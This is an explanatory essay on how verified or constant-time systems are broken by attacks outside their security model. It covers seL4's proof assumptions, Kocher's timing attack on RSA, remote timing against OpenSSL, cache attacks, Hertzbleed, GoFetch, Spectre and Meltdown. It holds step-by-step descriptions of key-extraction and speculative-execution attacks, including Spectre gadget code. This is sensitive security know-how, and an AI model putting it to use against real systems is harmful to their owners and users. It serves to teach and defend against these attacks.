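# Side channels and new attack classes: how systems are broken outside their security model

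## What a security proof covers and what it assumes

A side-channel attack recovers secrets from how a computer behaves while it runs, such as how long a calculation takes or which data it leaves in fast memory. A fault attack makes the hardware compute or store a wrong value, so the software continues from a state its design rules out. Since the 1990s, researchers have used both to break systems whose code worked exactly as intended. The engineers had reasoned about an idealised computer that reveals only its outputs and keeps stored data unchanged, but the real computers behaved differently.

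Formal verification is the most rigorous version of that reasoning. Engineers state in logic what a program should do and then prove that it does so, with a second program checking every step. The best-studied case is an operating-system kernel named seL4. If its proof contains no error, even a much more capable attacker cannot break the system as long as the proof's assumptions about the machine and the attacker hold. If any of those assumptions fails, the attacker might succeed. It is harder to determine how often that happens and what sort of attacker it takes.

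### The three parts of a guarantee

seL4 is a microkernel, the minimal core of an operating system. It controls access to memory and processor time, passes messages between programs and otherwise keeps them apart. The verified version for RISC-V processors has about 10,000 lines of code, according to seL4's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Its developers finished the first large proof in 2009 and have added others since. In August the verification company Proofcraft (2026) completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors.

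A security guarantee needs a model of the system, a description of what the attacker can do, and a property that holds against that attacker. Together these make up the security model.

The model of seL4 is a state machine. Its states record memory, processor registers and some machine settings, and its transitions are system calls, interrupts and ordinary program instructions. A specification sets out how the kernel may behave. The proof of functional correctness then shows that, for every starting state s and every sequence of transitions t,

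states the C code can reach from s by t ⊆ states the specification allows from s by t

so the C code never does anything outside the specification. This took around 25 person-years. It also made later proofs much cheaper, because the developers could prove security properties of the short specification and carry them over to the C code.

*seL4*, the 2013 paper by Murray, Matichuk and colleagues that presented the first confidentiality proof, gives the clearest statement of the attacker's powers. It treats every program that runs after start-up as malicious and assumes that all of them work together. The attacker knows the complete code and configuration, and may run any sequence of instructions or try any kernel call. The model sets no limit on skill, time or computing power. The theorem covers all possible programs, including ones no human would think of writing, so greater ability gives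 an attacker no advantage within the model. But the paper also assumes a physically secured machine with a single processor and trustworthy hardware, and the theorem guarantees nothing against an attacker who can get outside that setting.

The property rules out unauthorised flows of information between partitions, the compartments into which the kernel divides the system. It concerns pairs of reachable states that look identical to a partition p and agree about the scheduler, and also about the running partition if that partition has permission to send to p. The states may differ in everything else, including secrets. After the machine takes one step from each state, the two resulting states must still look identical to p. If this holds for every such pair, no sequence of steps, however long, reveals a forbidden secret to p.

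The theorem's guarantee depends on what "look identical" means. Murray and colleagues compare memory and registers, and their model has no fine-grained clock. Two runs can therefore count as identical to p even if one takes 50% longer than the other.

### What seL4's developers take as given

An assumption is a statement about hardware, software or the attacker that a proof takes as given. *What the Proofs Assume* is the seL4 developers' unusually frank list of the assumptions their proofs rely on.

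Some of the proof's assumptions concern code that it doesn't cover. The developers assume that the kernel's roughly 340 lines of Arm assembly are correct. These lines are mainly for entering and leaving the kernel and for accessing hardware directly. The developers also assume that about 1,200 lines of boot code are correct. The proof starts only after that code has loaded the kernel and put it in a consistent initial state.

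The developers assume that the hardware behaves as the formal model predicts, within its normal operating conditions and without tampering. They list cache management as a separate assumption. Caches are small, fast memories that hold copies of recently used data, and the processor keeps a similar store for translating addresses. The model leaves both out, so the developers assume that the assembly code manages them properly and that neither affects what the kernel does. Virtual memory, which gives each program its own view of memory, is partly proved and partly assumed. The developers proved a set of conditions under which the kernel's own memory accesses behave normally, but they did not check by machine that the set is complete, so readers have to trust them on that.

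Direct memory access (DMA) lets devices such as network cards read and write memory without going through the processor, so a device could overwrite the kernel. The proof therefore applies only if DMA devices are absent or behave correctly, and in practice someone has to verify their drivers too.

The last entry applies only to confidentiality. Secrets would be safe without qualification only if the hardware model included every channel through which information can travel. "We know this not to be the case," the developers write. The proof covers storage channels inside the kernel but not timing channels.

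A side channel is a physical or timing effect of a computation that reveals information its specified outputs do not. When a sender uses such an effect deliberately to leak information, it is a covert channel. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, explains the usual case with a Trojan and a Spy, two programs that share no memory. The Trojan, which holds a secret, varies which of its own data it accesses, and this changes what is in the cache. The Spy then times its own code and reads the message from the delays. This is a timing channel. In a storage channel, the sender leaves a value that the receiver later loads. Caches are part of the microarchitecture, the internal parts of a processor that its instruction set does not describe, so a model built from the instruction set omits them. *Time Protection* (2018) called isolation in space "a solved problem" but said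 isolation in time was not. Sison and others are still working on a proof about timing for seL4, which depends on new commitments from hardware makers.

A proof that assumes "trusted hardware" also leaves out some attacks that need no physical access to the machine. In The Invisible Things' *On Formally Verified Microkernels (and on attacking them)* (2010), Joanna Rutkowska, who worked on the security-focused operating system Qubes, sketched one such attack. The attacker remotely exploits a flaw in a network card, replaces the card's internal software so that the change survives a restart, and from there subverts the machine's trusted start-up. The attacker then controls the kernel, even if it has been verified. Gerwin Klein, who led the seL4 proof project, mostly agreed in the comments. His team had aimed the verified version at embedded devices, where the builder controls every component,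 and had proved only that the kernel does what its specification says. In 2010, that was not yet a proof of any security property.

The proof also rests on two more basic assumptions, that the logic is consistent and that the proof checker, Isabelle/HOL, checked the proof correctly. The seL4 developers think both are very likely true and tell readers to worry about the other assumptions instead. That seems right for a team checking its own honest work, but checkers do have faults. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes one in Lean, a different proof checker, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days later, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) described a fix for another, which Ramana Kumar had found. Either fault could have made Lean accept a proof of a false statement, but only if a malicious program was written to exploit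 it, so these faults matter most to people who accept proofs from strangers.

### A valid theorem and a broken machine

In *BP*, Murray and van Oorschot (2018) explain in general terms how a system can be insecure even when its proof is sound. Toby Murray was also the first author of the confidentiality paper, so he is criticizing a kind of work he has done himself.

"Security" might mean that a system could withstand the attacks people carry out over some period, every possible attack, or every attack open to an adversary with specified powers. Proofs establish the third kind of security, but the public takes them to mean that a system can withstand every possible attack. In February 2018, Google listed over 8,300 pages that mentioned seL4 alongside words like "unhackable" or "bug free", while the project's FAQ explained why the proofs do not guarantee this.

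They attribute the confusion to mixing two kinds of statement. A proof deduces a conclusion about a model from axioms and rules, so no observation can refute it. "This machine is secure" is an empirical claim that the next experiment may refute. Their example is Rowhammer, a fault attack that flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing nearby cells. The formal model assumes, without stating it, that a memory cell changes only when something writes to that cell. Rowhammer violates this assumption, so an attacker can change memory that should be out of reach even though the theorem about the model remains true.

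A second example is two lines of C that check an array index before using it:

```
if (i < ARRAY_LEN){
  r = a[i]; }
```

Spectre, an attack disclosed in January 2018, showed that a claim proved in a model of a processor can be false on the real one. Suppose a program checks that i is within the bounds of array a before reading a[i] into r. By modelling the code and the cache, one could prove that on a modern x86 processor the program changes only those parts of the data cache that can hold i, r or a, because it never performs the read if i is too large. But the processor may guess that the check will succeed and fetch a[i] early. If the guess is wrong, it discards the value, but the cache keeps a trace of an address beyond the end of the array. An engineer can add this behaviour to the model and prove a claim that accounts for it. Murray and van Oorschot argue that nothing rules out some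 other exotic processor feature that the model will need next year.

seL4 itself supplied a small case of this. In the confidentiality paper Murray and colleagues had warned that their proof might miss a storage channel if a processor had registers that the kernel never read and therefore never cleared. They imagined it happening on some new platform after a careless port. Within a month of their writing this, Anna Lyons found such a channel on ARMv6, the platform they had verified. The kernel failed to clear a piece of processor state that tracks exclusive access to memory, and one thread could conceivably have used it to signal to another. The hardware model had no such piece of state in it, because the kernel never used it.

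### Where the doubt goes

Klein, quoted by Murray and van Oorschot, said the proof is valuable because it takes 7,500 lines of C "out of the equation" and leaves attackers and auditors with the rest. Van Oorschot and Cormac Herley had made the same point in 2017, writing that a formal guarantee shifts doubt to its assumptions. An evaluator can therefore examine the hardware instead of reading kernel code.

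According to the seL4 developers' own tally, published with the proofs, nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code since 2009. Over the same period, they found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including boot code and the assumptions about hardware and compilers. This is the pattern one would expect if the proof had moved the doubt to where Klein said. It is weaker evidence about security than about correctness, because a count of defects shows little about how hard anyone tried to attack the assumptions.

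The list of assumptions is short, but a single line such as "the hardware works correctly" covers an entire processor, whose maker does not publish most of its internal design. Even the documented part is hard to check. Murray and van Oorschot examined another team's isolation proof for Arm processors and found that its model incorrectly describes instructions whose results Arm's manual leaves unpredictable. They thought the mismatch was harmless for that proof, but spotting it requires carefully reading about 7,000 lines of formal definitions.

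How much of a proof's value survives when one assumption fails depends partly on which theorems rely on that assumption. In seL4, only the confidentiality proof assumes there are no side channels. An attacker with a timing channel can therefore learn secrets, but this does not affect the integrity proof, which shows that programs cannot modify data without authorisation. A flipped bit in the kernel's own memory is far worse, because every theorem assumes that memory works correctly.

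### Bugs, variants and new attack classes

Many defenders want something that takes less work than a full proof, and a common choice is bug-class elimination, which makes a whole kind of programming error impossible. seL4 gets this as a by-product of its functional correctness proof. *What the Proof Implies* lists buffer overflows (writing past the end of a block of memory), null-pointer dereferences, memory leaks and undefined behaviour among the errors the proof excludes, provided its assumptions hold. A memory-safe language such as Rust is designed to prevent some of these errors without a proof for each program. The compiler rejects some dangerous code, and run-time checks stop the rest.

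Memory safety guarantees that a program, in the parts where the language enforces its rules, never reads or writes memory it has no right to use. It does not guarantee that the program checks the right password or gives administrator rights only to administrators. It also does not cover code that opts out of the rules, faults in the compiler and supporting libraries, or timing. The bounds check in Murray and van Oorschot's example is the same check that a memory-safe language inserts to protect an array, and Spectre bypasses it without the program breaking any rule of the language.

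This year, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) reported a fault in a supporting library, found by running a Lean-verified version of the compression library zlib on automatically generated inputs. The application code produced no memory errors in over 105 million executions, according to jmason.ie's link post of the same title (2026). The two bugs found were both outside what the proofs cover. One was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs depend on. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.1* (2026) attributes the bug to an arithmetic overflow in calculating how much memory to allocate.

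That is an ordinary bug, a well-understood mistake in a particular piece of code that a small patch removed. Unverified software contains many vulnerabilities, and finding them has become cheap. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, from November 2026, reports an automated pipeline that validated and patched 948 flaws in the Linux kernel that could give a local user extra privileges. The run cost $1.2 million, or under $1,300 per flaw.

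An attack class is a group of attacks that violate the same assumption. Rowhammer started a new class because designers everywhere had assumed that a memory cell keeps its value until something writes to it. Patching a single program doesn't solve the problem, and every proof that used the assumption needs to be rechecked.

A variant violates an assumption that people already know to be false, or evades a defence built in response. Among the cache attacks that Sison lists, Prime+Probe, published in 2006, showed that cache timing reveals which memory another program uses. Flush+Reload, from 2014, exploits the same fact by a different and more precise method. It was an advance for attackers, but a defender who had taken the earlier result seriously already knew which assumption to drop. Some attacks are harder to classify. Lyons's channel on ARMv6 looks like a variant because it was a storage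 channel of a kind that Murray and colleagues had described in print, but nobody had suspected that particular piece of the processor.

How strong a defender needs to be depends partly on the kind of attack. A capability threshold is a fixed level of skill or tools that, once reached, lets a defender stay secure however strong the attacker becomes. A correct proof over a model that left nothing out would put a defender past such a threshold. Capability parity means that defenders are about as capable as attackers, and security depends on parity if it fails once attackers become more capable. Security would depend on parity, for example, if a defender could stay safe only by finding every new attack class before the attacker did.

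## How timing attacks extract keys from correct programs

Timing attacks usually target cryptographic software, because a key is short and many systems use the same one thousands of times. The attacks date from 1996, when Paul Kocher's *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* described how to recover a complete private key from measured running times. People already knew that timing could leak some information, but one might have expected an attacker to learn only a little, such as how many 1s the key contains.

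### Guessing a key one bit at a time

RSA and Diffie-Hellman, two long-established methods of public-key cryptography, both rely on the calculation

R = y^x mod n

which raises y to the power x and keeps the remainder after division by n. The exponent x is the secret key. The attacker knows n and can learn y by eavesdropping.

Because x is hundreds of bits long, no computer can multiply y by itself x times. The simple method that Kocher analysed goes through the bits of x in order, keeping a running value s that starts at 1. If the current bit is 1, the program multiplies s by y and takes the remainder modulo n, and if the bit is 0, it skips that multiplication. In both cases it then squares s modulo n and moves on to the next bit.

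Each 1 in the key therefore requires an extra multiplication, but the total time would reveal only roughly how many 1s there are. To get the individual bits, Kocher used the fact that the time a multiplication takes also depends slightly on the numbers being multiplied. An attacker who has worked out the first few bits can compute s exactly as the victim did. If the attacker also knows the software, they can predict, for every y observed, how long the next step would take if the next bit were 0 and if it were 1.

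The attacker then subtracts the predicted times from the measured ones. If the guess is right, this removes a real source of variation, so the remaining times vary less. If the guess is wrong, the predicted times are for a calculation that never happened, so subtracting them adds unrelated variation. In the following example, with invented timings, the true bit is 1.

| Message | Measured time | Predicted step if bit is 1 | Time left | Predicted step if bit is 0 | Time left |
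|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 127 | 23 | 104 | 13 | 114 |
| B | 121 | 17 | 104 | 7 | 114 |
| C | 119 | 23 | 96 | 7 | 112 |
| D | 113 | 17 | 96 | 13 | 100 |
| Variance | 25 | | 16 | | 34 |

The variance (the average squared distance from the mean) falls from 25 to 16 after the right guess and rises to 34 after the wrong one. The attacker accepts 1 as the bit's value, keeps the times left over and repeats the test on the next bit. Four messages are enough here only because the invented numbers contain no chance correlations.

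In general, suppose the key has w bits, each step's time has variance Var(t), and the measurement error has variance Var(e). If an attacker has guessed b bits and only the first c are right, the expected variance of the remaining times is

Var(e) + (w + b − 2c) · Var(t)

(Kocher's paper prints w − b + 2c, apparently a slip, since he then says that each correct step lowers the variance by Var(t) and each wrong one raises it by the same amount.) The formula also shows why mistakes don't ruin the attack. After one wrong bit, the attacker's value of s is wrong too, so no later guess lowers the variance, and the attacker notices this and goes back.

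Kocher tested the statistics on RSAREF, a cryptographic toolkit, running on a 120 MHz Pentium. A full exponentiation with a 256-bit exponent took about 420,000 microseconds, with a standard deviation of only 235 microseconds. He predicted that 250 timings would distinguish a right guess from a wrong one 84% of the time, and measured 88.5%. The attack took only about four times as much computation as the victim had done. But he had accurate timings, and his attacks on some faster versions of RSA were still theoretical.

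Kocher wrote that one defence, making every operation take the same time, is hard to implement because compilers, caches and individual instructions all introduce variation. Random delays help less than expected because the attacker can average them out. The number of measurements needed grows with the square of the noise, so raising the standard deviation from 10 milliseconds to 1 second raises a requirement of 1,000 measurements to 10 million. Kocher preferred blinding, in which the program multiplies y by a secret random number before the exponentiation and corrects the result afterwards. The attacker then does not know the input to the exponentiation and cannot predict any of its steps.

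### An attack across a campus network

Seven years later, many cryptographic libraries still had no defence against timing attacks. *Remote Timing Attacks are Practical* (Brumley and Boneh, 2003) showed that the attacks worked on busy web servers, and that the usual way of speeding up RSA did not prevent them. Engineers had generally believed that the attacks worked on smartcards and similar devices, but that a busy web server ran too many other processes for anyone to time a decryption. They had also thought that the speedup protected RSA.

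An RSA key contains two secret primes, p and q, whose product N is public. Fast implementations calculate separately modulo p and modulo q. An attacker who knows neither prime cannot simulate those calculations, which Kocher's method requires, so Brumley and Boneh used timing to search for q.

Their target, the widely used library OpenSSL, reduced numbers modulo q by a method that sometimes needs an extra subtraction. When the server decrypts a number g, the chance of that subtraction at each step is

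(g mod q) / 2R

where R is a fixed power of 2. As g rises towards q, extra subtractions become more common, and once g passes q they suddenly become rare. OpenSSL also switched between two multiplication routines, which caused another jump in the same place but in the opposite direction. An attacker who knows the leading bits of q can send two numbers that begin with those bits, one with the next bit set to 0 and the other with it set to 1. If the decryption times differ sharply, q lies between the two numbers and the bit is 0. If they are close, q lies above both and the bit is 1.

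The difference for a single number was too small to use, so Brumley and Boneh timed 400 neighbouring numbers seven times each for every guess. This took 1,433,600 queries and about two hours for a 1024-bit key. They needed to recover only the top half of q, because a known method finds the rest. They recovered every key they tried. These tests ran on one 2.4 GHz Pentium 4, but the attack also worked against an Apache web server about half a mile away, behind three routers and several switches.

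Repeating the queries had averaged out the noise. The result refuted the belief about servers, at least for an attacker on the same local network. Brumley and Boneh did not test the attack over the open internet, where delays vary more, but estimated that it would work where the variation was below about a millisecond. They also found that an ordinary debugging option cut the queries needed to about a third of a million, and that a small, unrelated efficiency patch changed the size of the leak. A developer who found one build safe would therefore have learned little about the next.

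Blinding defeated the attack. OpenSSL already offered it as an option, and the library and several others then turned it on by default. By the definitions used here, Brumley and Boneh had found a very good variant. Both the false assumption and blinding had been public since 1996.

### Reading another program's cache

Kocher had mentioned caches as a source of timing variation. An attacker who can run a program on the victim's machine can learn much more from the caches than from the total running time.

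A processor copies data from main memory into its cache in fixed blocks called lines, often 64 bytes long. It divides the cache into sets of a few lines each, and each memory address belongs to one set. When a set is full, loading a new line pushes out an old one. Programs that share a cache can therefore push out each other's data, even when they can't read it.

Prime+Probe, which Osvik and colleagues introduced in attacks on the encryption standard AES, has three steps. The attacker fills a cache set with their own data, lets the victim run, and then times how long it takes to read that data again. If every read is fast, the victim probably didn't use that set. A slow read means something, usually the victim, loaded a line there and displaced the attacker's data. The attacker can repeat this for other sets to work out which lines the victim used in its own memory.

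Many AES programs read a table entry at a position found by combining a byte of the message with a byte of the key. A table of 256 four-byte entries fills 16 cache lines of 64 bytes each. An attacker who learns which line the program read knows the top four bits of the position, and if they also know the message, they can calculate the top four bits of the key byte. The attacker gets the remaining bits by combining more observations.

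### Constant-time code

The standard defence is constant-time code, whose branches, memory addresses and variable-time instructions do not depend on secrets. Its total running time may still depend on public facts such as the length of a message. To choose between a and b according to a secret bit, for example, a programmer avoids an "if" and writes

```
mask = 0 - bit
r = (a & mask) | (b & ~mask)
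```

Constant-time code can replace a branch on a secret bit with an unsigned mask that is all 1s if the bit is 1 and all 0s if it is 0, so the same instructions run in both cases. To look up a value in a table, the code reads every entry and keeps the one it needs.

*SoK* (Billy Bob Brumley, 2026; not the Brumley of the 2003 attack) traces how this rule developed. A version from 2004–2005, designed for simple chips without caches, prohibited secret-dependent branches but allowed secret-dependent table lookups. Cache attacks made those lookups unsafe on ordinary processors, and by 2006 the stricter rule had taken shape. Intel tried a compromise that let secrets affect which part of a cache line a program read, but not which line. Researchers had warned against this, and in 2016 the CacheBleed attack exploited it to recover RSA keys.

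The stricter rule still assumes that the hardware takes the same time to run a permitted instruction whatever data it handles. Multiplication on some older 32-bit Arm chips took between two and five clock cycles depending on the operands. The KyberSlash attack exploited division instructions that compilers had put into many implementations of Kyber, an encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Programmers can avoid such instructions once they know about them, but the problem keeps recurring, most recently as a 2026 vulnerability in a Rust library for digital signatures. Compilers can also break the rule when the source code obeys it. In Clangover, the Clang compiler turned one line of source code for ML-KEM, the standardised version of Kyber, into a branch on secret data, and tools that checked only the source code did not detect the problem.

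### When the data changes the clock

*Hertzbleed* (Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues, 2022) showed that even instructions that take a fixed number of clock cycles can leak data through timing. Modern processors lower their clock frequency under heavy load to stay within a power limit. The power they draw depends partly on the data, including how many bits are 1 and how many change from one operation to the next. Two runs can therefore take the same number of cycles but different amounts of time, because the cycles are longer in one of them.

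Wang and colleagues ran a single shift instruction in a loop on an Intel i7-9700 and changed only its input. The processor alternated between 4.3 and 4.4 GHz, and it spent more time at the lower speed when the input had more 1s. This effect is small and reflects average power use over millions of cycles, so an attacker cannot read a key directly from it. The researchers needed a way to make a single key bit affect a large amount of computation.

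"Hertzbleed" describes a timing attack on SIKE, then a candidate for encryption that would resist quantum computers. The attacker sent the server ciphertexts malformed so that, if the key bit under attack differed from the bit before it, the arithmetic produced a zero and then kept operating on zeros until the end. This used less power, so the processor ran faster. Against Cloudflare's implementation, the attacker sent 300 requests at once and timed the last reply. A time of 660.2 milliseconds or less indicated that the server was computing with zeros, and 662.5 or more indicated that it was not. With 400 repetitions for each bit, the attack recovered a 378-bit key in 36 hours. Microsoft's implementation took 89 hours. Both companies had written their code to run in constant time, and the attacker needed only a connection to the same network.

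Cloudflare and Microsoft responded by rejecting the malformed ciphertexts, which slowed decryption by 5% and 11% respectively. This protected SIKE but left the processor unchanged. Intel's *Software Developer Guidance for Power Advisory* (2022) stated that all Intel processors were affected, rated the problem as medium severity and referred cryptographic developers to guidance on protecting their software. According to the researchers' web page, *Hertzbleed Attack*, neither Intel nor AMD planned to change the processors' microcode, the low-level instructions that a maker can update. Turning off frequency boosting stopped the leak in the researchers' tests but made the processor much slower. According to HKCERT, Intel objected that the throttling can occur with or without boosting. In 2023 the researchers extended the attack to constant-time implementations of two other cryptosystems, ECDSA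 and Classic McEliece.

### When the processor treats data as an address

Prefetchers load data into the cache before a program uses it. Most predict the next address from those the program has already used, which reveals nothing secret if the program is constant-time. Apple's M-series chips have another kind that also examines the data itself. If a value looks like a memory address, the prefetcher may fetch whatever is stored there.

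An earlier project, Augury, discovered this prefetcher but reported that it operated only when a program stepped through an array of addresses in an unusual way. *GoFetch* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that loading a single value could be enough to activate it. This undermines constant-time code, because the processor can use a secret as an address even when the program never does.

Suppose a program takes the bitwise XOR of a secret s and an attacker's input x and stores the result. The attacker chooses x so that the result looks like a particular address only if a guess about s is correct, then uses Prime+Probe to check whether the processor fetched data from that address. In the attack on Kyber, the probe took about 713 clock ticks after a fetch and 616 without one. Chen and colleagues collected the measurements in 59 minutes and spent another five hours computing the full key.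 They also extracted keys from RSA, Diffie-Hellman and the signature scheme Dilithium. A 2048-bit RSA key took less than an hour, according to a report quoted in Security Boulevard's *Apple M-Series FAIL* (2024).

The attacker must run a program on the victim's machine, but the program needs no special privileges. OpenSSL's developers told Chen and colleagues that such attacks fell outside their threat model, and the developers of Go's cryptography library considered the risk low. Apple said it was investigating. The team behind Kyber and Dilithium agreed that, until the hardware changed, software could run on the chips' slower efficiency cores, which lacked the prefetcher. On the M3, programs can turn the prefetcher off with an existing setting meant to make instruction timing independent of data, but the setting doesn't turn it off on the M1 or M2. According to the project's page, *GoFetch*,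 an engineer found another switch for those chips in April 2024, but macOS didn't support it at the time. Intel's 13th-generation processors have a similar prefetcher, but the original attack didn't work on it. By December 2024, the researchers had found new ways to leak information through it.

### The advice in 2026

The vendors still recommend constant-time code. In February, AMD (2026) published guidance that adds blinding and masking against attacks that exploit power and frequency. Masking combines a secret with fresh random numbers so that the values the processor handles no longer correlate with the secret. AMD's *IOLeak* notice, which covers another attack that uses frequency scaling, refers developers to the same kinds of defence. For prefetchers, *SplittingSecrets* (2026) proposes a compiler-based defence, and *SecDMP* (2026) proposes a provably secure hardware design.

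One response has been to narrow the security model. Since 2019, OpenSSL has not issued security bulletins for side channels that require the attacker to be on the same physical machine. This is reasonable for a small team with limited time, but it does little for a cloud customer who shares a processor with strangers. Developers also tend to apply constant-time rules only to the cipher itself. Billy Bob Brumley found that both OpenSSL and Google's BoringSSL leaked timing information while loading certain private keys, before any encryption began. The signal from BoringSSL was several orders of magnitude stronger than the one from OpenSSL, even though BoringSSL's developers had adopted the stricter threat model.

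All of these attacks relied on information leaked by the machine, not on a weakness in the cipher's mathematics. Some used mathematics to complete a key after part of it had leaked. Hertzbleed did not contradict SIKE's security proof. SIKE's validity check rejected every malformed ciphertext, but the time the server spent on the preceding steps had already leaked information. Wouter Castryck, Thomas Decru and others later broke SIKE's mathematics in unrelated work that needed no timings.

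## How Spectre and Meltdown leak data through discarded instructions

Before 2018, timing attacks revealed only data that a program was using, so developers could harden the cipher and leave the rest of the program alone. Spectre and Meltdown, disclosed in January of that year, removed this limit. They make a processor run instructions whose results it will discard, then recover the data those instructions read. *Spectre is here to stay* (Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues, 2019) pointed out that this endangers even data in memory that no program is using.

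### Running ahead of the program

A value that isn't in the cache can take several hundred clock cycles to arrive from main memory. If a program needs that value to decide what to do next, a simple processor waits. A fast one guesses. Its branch predictor keeps records of how earlier branches went, and the processor uses them to pick a path, saves a copy of its registers and starts running the instructions on that path. If the guess was right, it keeps the results and has saved a lot of time. If the guess was wrong, it restores the saved registers and takes the other path. Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018), in *Spectre Attacks*, use the name transient instructions for those that the processor runs and then discards. (The first author is the Paul Kocher of the 1996 timing paper.)

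Processors also run instructions out of order even when there is nothing to guess. An instruction whose inputs are ready can run before an earlier one that is still waiting. The processor holds the results in a queue and makes them official in program order, a step called retirement. If an instruction is illegal, the processor discards it and everything after it in the program, including instructions that have already run.

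Discarding instructions restores everything that the instruction set describes, so the program continues as if the wrong path had never happened, but it does not restore the cache. Timing reveals what is in a cache, as the attacks on AES had shown years earlier. Designers had still assumed that leaving the cache changed was harmless, because a program can't read its contents directly and a wrong guess seemed only to slow the program down.

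The processor can also execute many instructions before it detects a mistake. On a Surface Pro 3 tablet, Kocher and colleagues put up to 188 simple instructions between a check and the forbidden read after it, and the read still happened.

### Reading past a bounds check

Spectre variant 1 works on code like this:

```
if (x < array1_size)
  y = array2[array1[x] * 256];
```

The attacker supplies x, perhaps as an argument to a system call. The first line keeps x within array1, a block of bytes. The second reads a byte from array1 and uses it to choose a position in array2, which has 65,536 bytes, or 256 for each possible byte value.

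The attacker first calls this code several times with valid values of x, which trains the branch predictor to predict that the check will succeed. The attacker then makes sure that array1_size is not in the cache and sends a value of x far outside the array. This value is the address of a secret byte elsewhere in the victim's memory minus the address where array1 starts, so array1[x] refers to the secret byte.

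While the processor waits for array1_size, it predicts that the check will succeed, as it did before, and reads the secret byte. Suppose the byte is 101, the code for the letter "e". The processor multiplies it by 256 and requests position 25,856 of array2, which brings that part of array2 into the cache. When array1_size arrives, the check fails because x is too large, and the processor discards both values but leaves the line from array2 in the cache.

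If the attacker can read array2, they time a read at positions 0, 256, 512 and so on. Only the read at position 25,856 is fast, and dividing by 256 gives the secret byte, 101. Multiplying by 256 puts each possible value of the secret byte on its own cache line. An attacker who can't read array2 can use Prime+Probe, or call the victim again with a valid x and time the call. If it finishes sooner than usual, that suggests the byte at that x equals the secret byte.

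Murray and van Oorschot's example had a bounds check followed by a single read, which leaves a trace of an address that the attacker chose and already knows. The attacker can learn the value stored there only if the program then uses it to compute the address of a second read. Kocher and colleagues searched a compiled victim program and the system's shared libraries for instruction sequences that do this, and found usable ones. An attacker who can run their own code alongside the victim's data, as a web page does in a browser, can write the sequence themselves.

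The unoptimised demonstration in "Spectre Attacks: Exploiting Speculative Execution" read about 10 kilobytes per second on a Microsoft Surface. The paper confirmed the vulnerability on several generations of Intel processors, on AMD's Ryzen, and on Samsung and Qualcomm phone chips. It also described a JavaScript version that read private memory of the Chrome process running it. Chrome had made its clock less precise to prevent timing attacks, so the JavaScript version started a second thread that only counted, and used the count as a clock.

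Spectre violates the assumption that discarded instructions reveal nothing. Much software depended on this unwritten assumption, including every bounds check that protects a secret. Spectre also affects constant-time code, because the rules for such code govern the path the program actually takes, and a transient path can break them.

Variant 2 exploits indirect branches rather than bounds checks. An indirect branch is a jump whose destination the program looks up while running. The processor predicts that destination from a table of past ones, the branch target buffer. An attacker can fill the table with misleading entries so that the victim transiently jumps to a gadget, a short piece of the victim's own code that happens to read a secret and leave a trace of it. This works even if the victim's code has no bugs. On the chips that Kocher and colleagues tested, training the predictor in one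 process affected its predictions in others, so the attacker could train it from a separate program. They found a suitable two-instruction gadget in a standard Windows library.

### Why Meltdown was easier to fix

Operating systems used to map the kernel's memory into the address space of every program and mark it as off limits. This made system calls faster, and it was safe as long as the processor enforced the marking. In Meltdown, an ordinary program tries to read a kernel address.

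*PerSpectron* (2026) explains that the processor checks permissions late and raises a fault only when the offending instruction reaches the end of the queue. In the meantime, the instructions behind it can use the forbidden value to load a particular cache line. The processor then discards all of them and raises the fault. The attacker's program catches the fault and times the cache, as in Spectre, but it doesn't need to train a predictor or find useful code in a victim.

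Meltdown breaks a narrower assumption, that a program can never compute with data it has no permission to read. Spectre does not break this assumption, because the victim in a Spectre attack reads its own memory, which it is allowed to do. The two are therefore separate attack classes under the definition used here, although both use transient execution and usually the same cache channel.

The difference also explains why Meltdown had a clean fix that let the processor keep guessing. A Linux patch named KAISER removed nearly all of the kernel's memory from the address space while ordinary programs ran, so the forbidden read could no longer reach it. Hardware makers could also have the processor withhold the value whenever the permission check fails, as Intel's later chips do.

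In Spectre, the comparison of x with array1_size is an ordinary comparison, so there is no failed permission check to enforce sooner, and the processor cannot tell that this comparison guards a secret. A programmer or compiler can add an instruction that halts speculation after the check, or adjust x so that it stays within the array even on the wrong path. They have to do this at every dangerous place, and doing it everywhere would lose much of the speed gained from speculation. Hiding the changes to the cache would not be enough either, because transient instructions can also leave other traces, such as by keeping the arithmetic units busy. Kocher and colleagues concluded that a sound solution needs new processor designs, and instruction sets that specify what a processor may leak.

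Mcilroy and colleagues describe the vulnerabilities as design flaws, not processor bugs, because the affected chips worked as their makers intended. They also find it troubling that "top minds" overlooked the flaws for decades.

### What Google's V8 team found

Mcilroy and colleagues worked on V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. V8 regularly runs untrusted code, and in 2018 it relied largely on the language to contain that code. JavaScript has no way to refer to an arbitrary memory address, and the engine checks every array access. In principle, a memory-safe language can separate programs as well as an operating system does, and researchers had built experimental operating systems that relied on this.

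Engineers on Google's V8 JavaScript engine attacked their own engine and tried to defend it. Their paper, "Spectre is here to stay", concludes that untrusted code can construct a "universal read gadget", which reads all the memory in its address space. On the hardware of the time, this defeated all confidentiality that a programming language enforces, and the engineers knew of no comprehensive defence in software.

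Their paper also has a short formal argument for why a correct processor can leak. Let σ be a state as the instruction set describes it, and μ a state of the real machine, including its caches and predictors. A function R maps each machine state to its visible state, so R(μ) = σ, and many machine states can share one visible state. The processor is correct if, for every run that the instruction set allows, the machine has a run that begins and ends in matching states.

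Now take a program that reads a secret bit, erases it, and ends in the same visible state φ either way. The machine might end in μ₀ if the bit was 0 and in μ₁ if it was 1, with

R(μ₀) = R(μ₁) = φ

The processor is still correct, because correctness concerns only φ. The bit is no longer in any state that the instruction set describes, but the machine still holds it. If the next instruction runs faster from μ₁ than from μ₀, a program with a clock can recover the bit. A proof that the processor implements its instruction set correctly therefore gives no protection against this leak, and neither does a proof of type safety that treats the instruction set as the whole machine.

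Browsers made their clocks coarser to hinder these attacks, but Mcilroy and colleagues describe a way to amplify even the smallest timing difference until a clock of any resolution can detect it.

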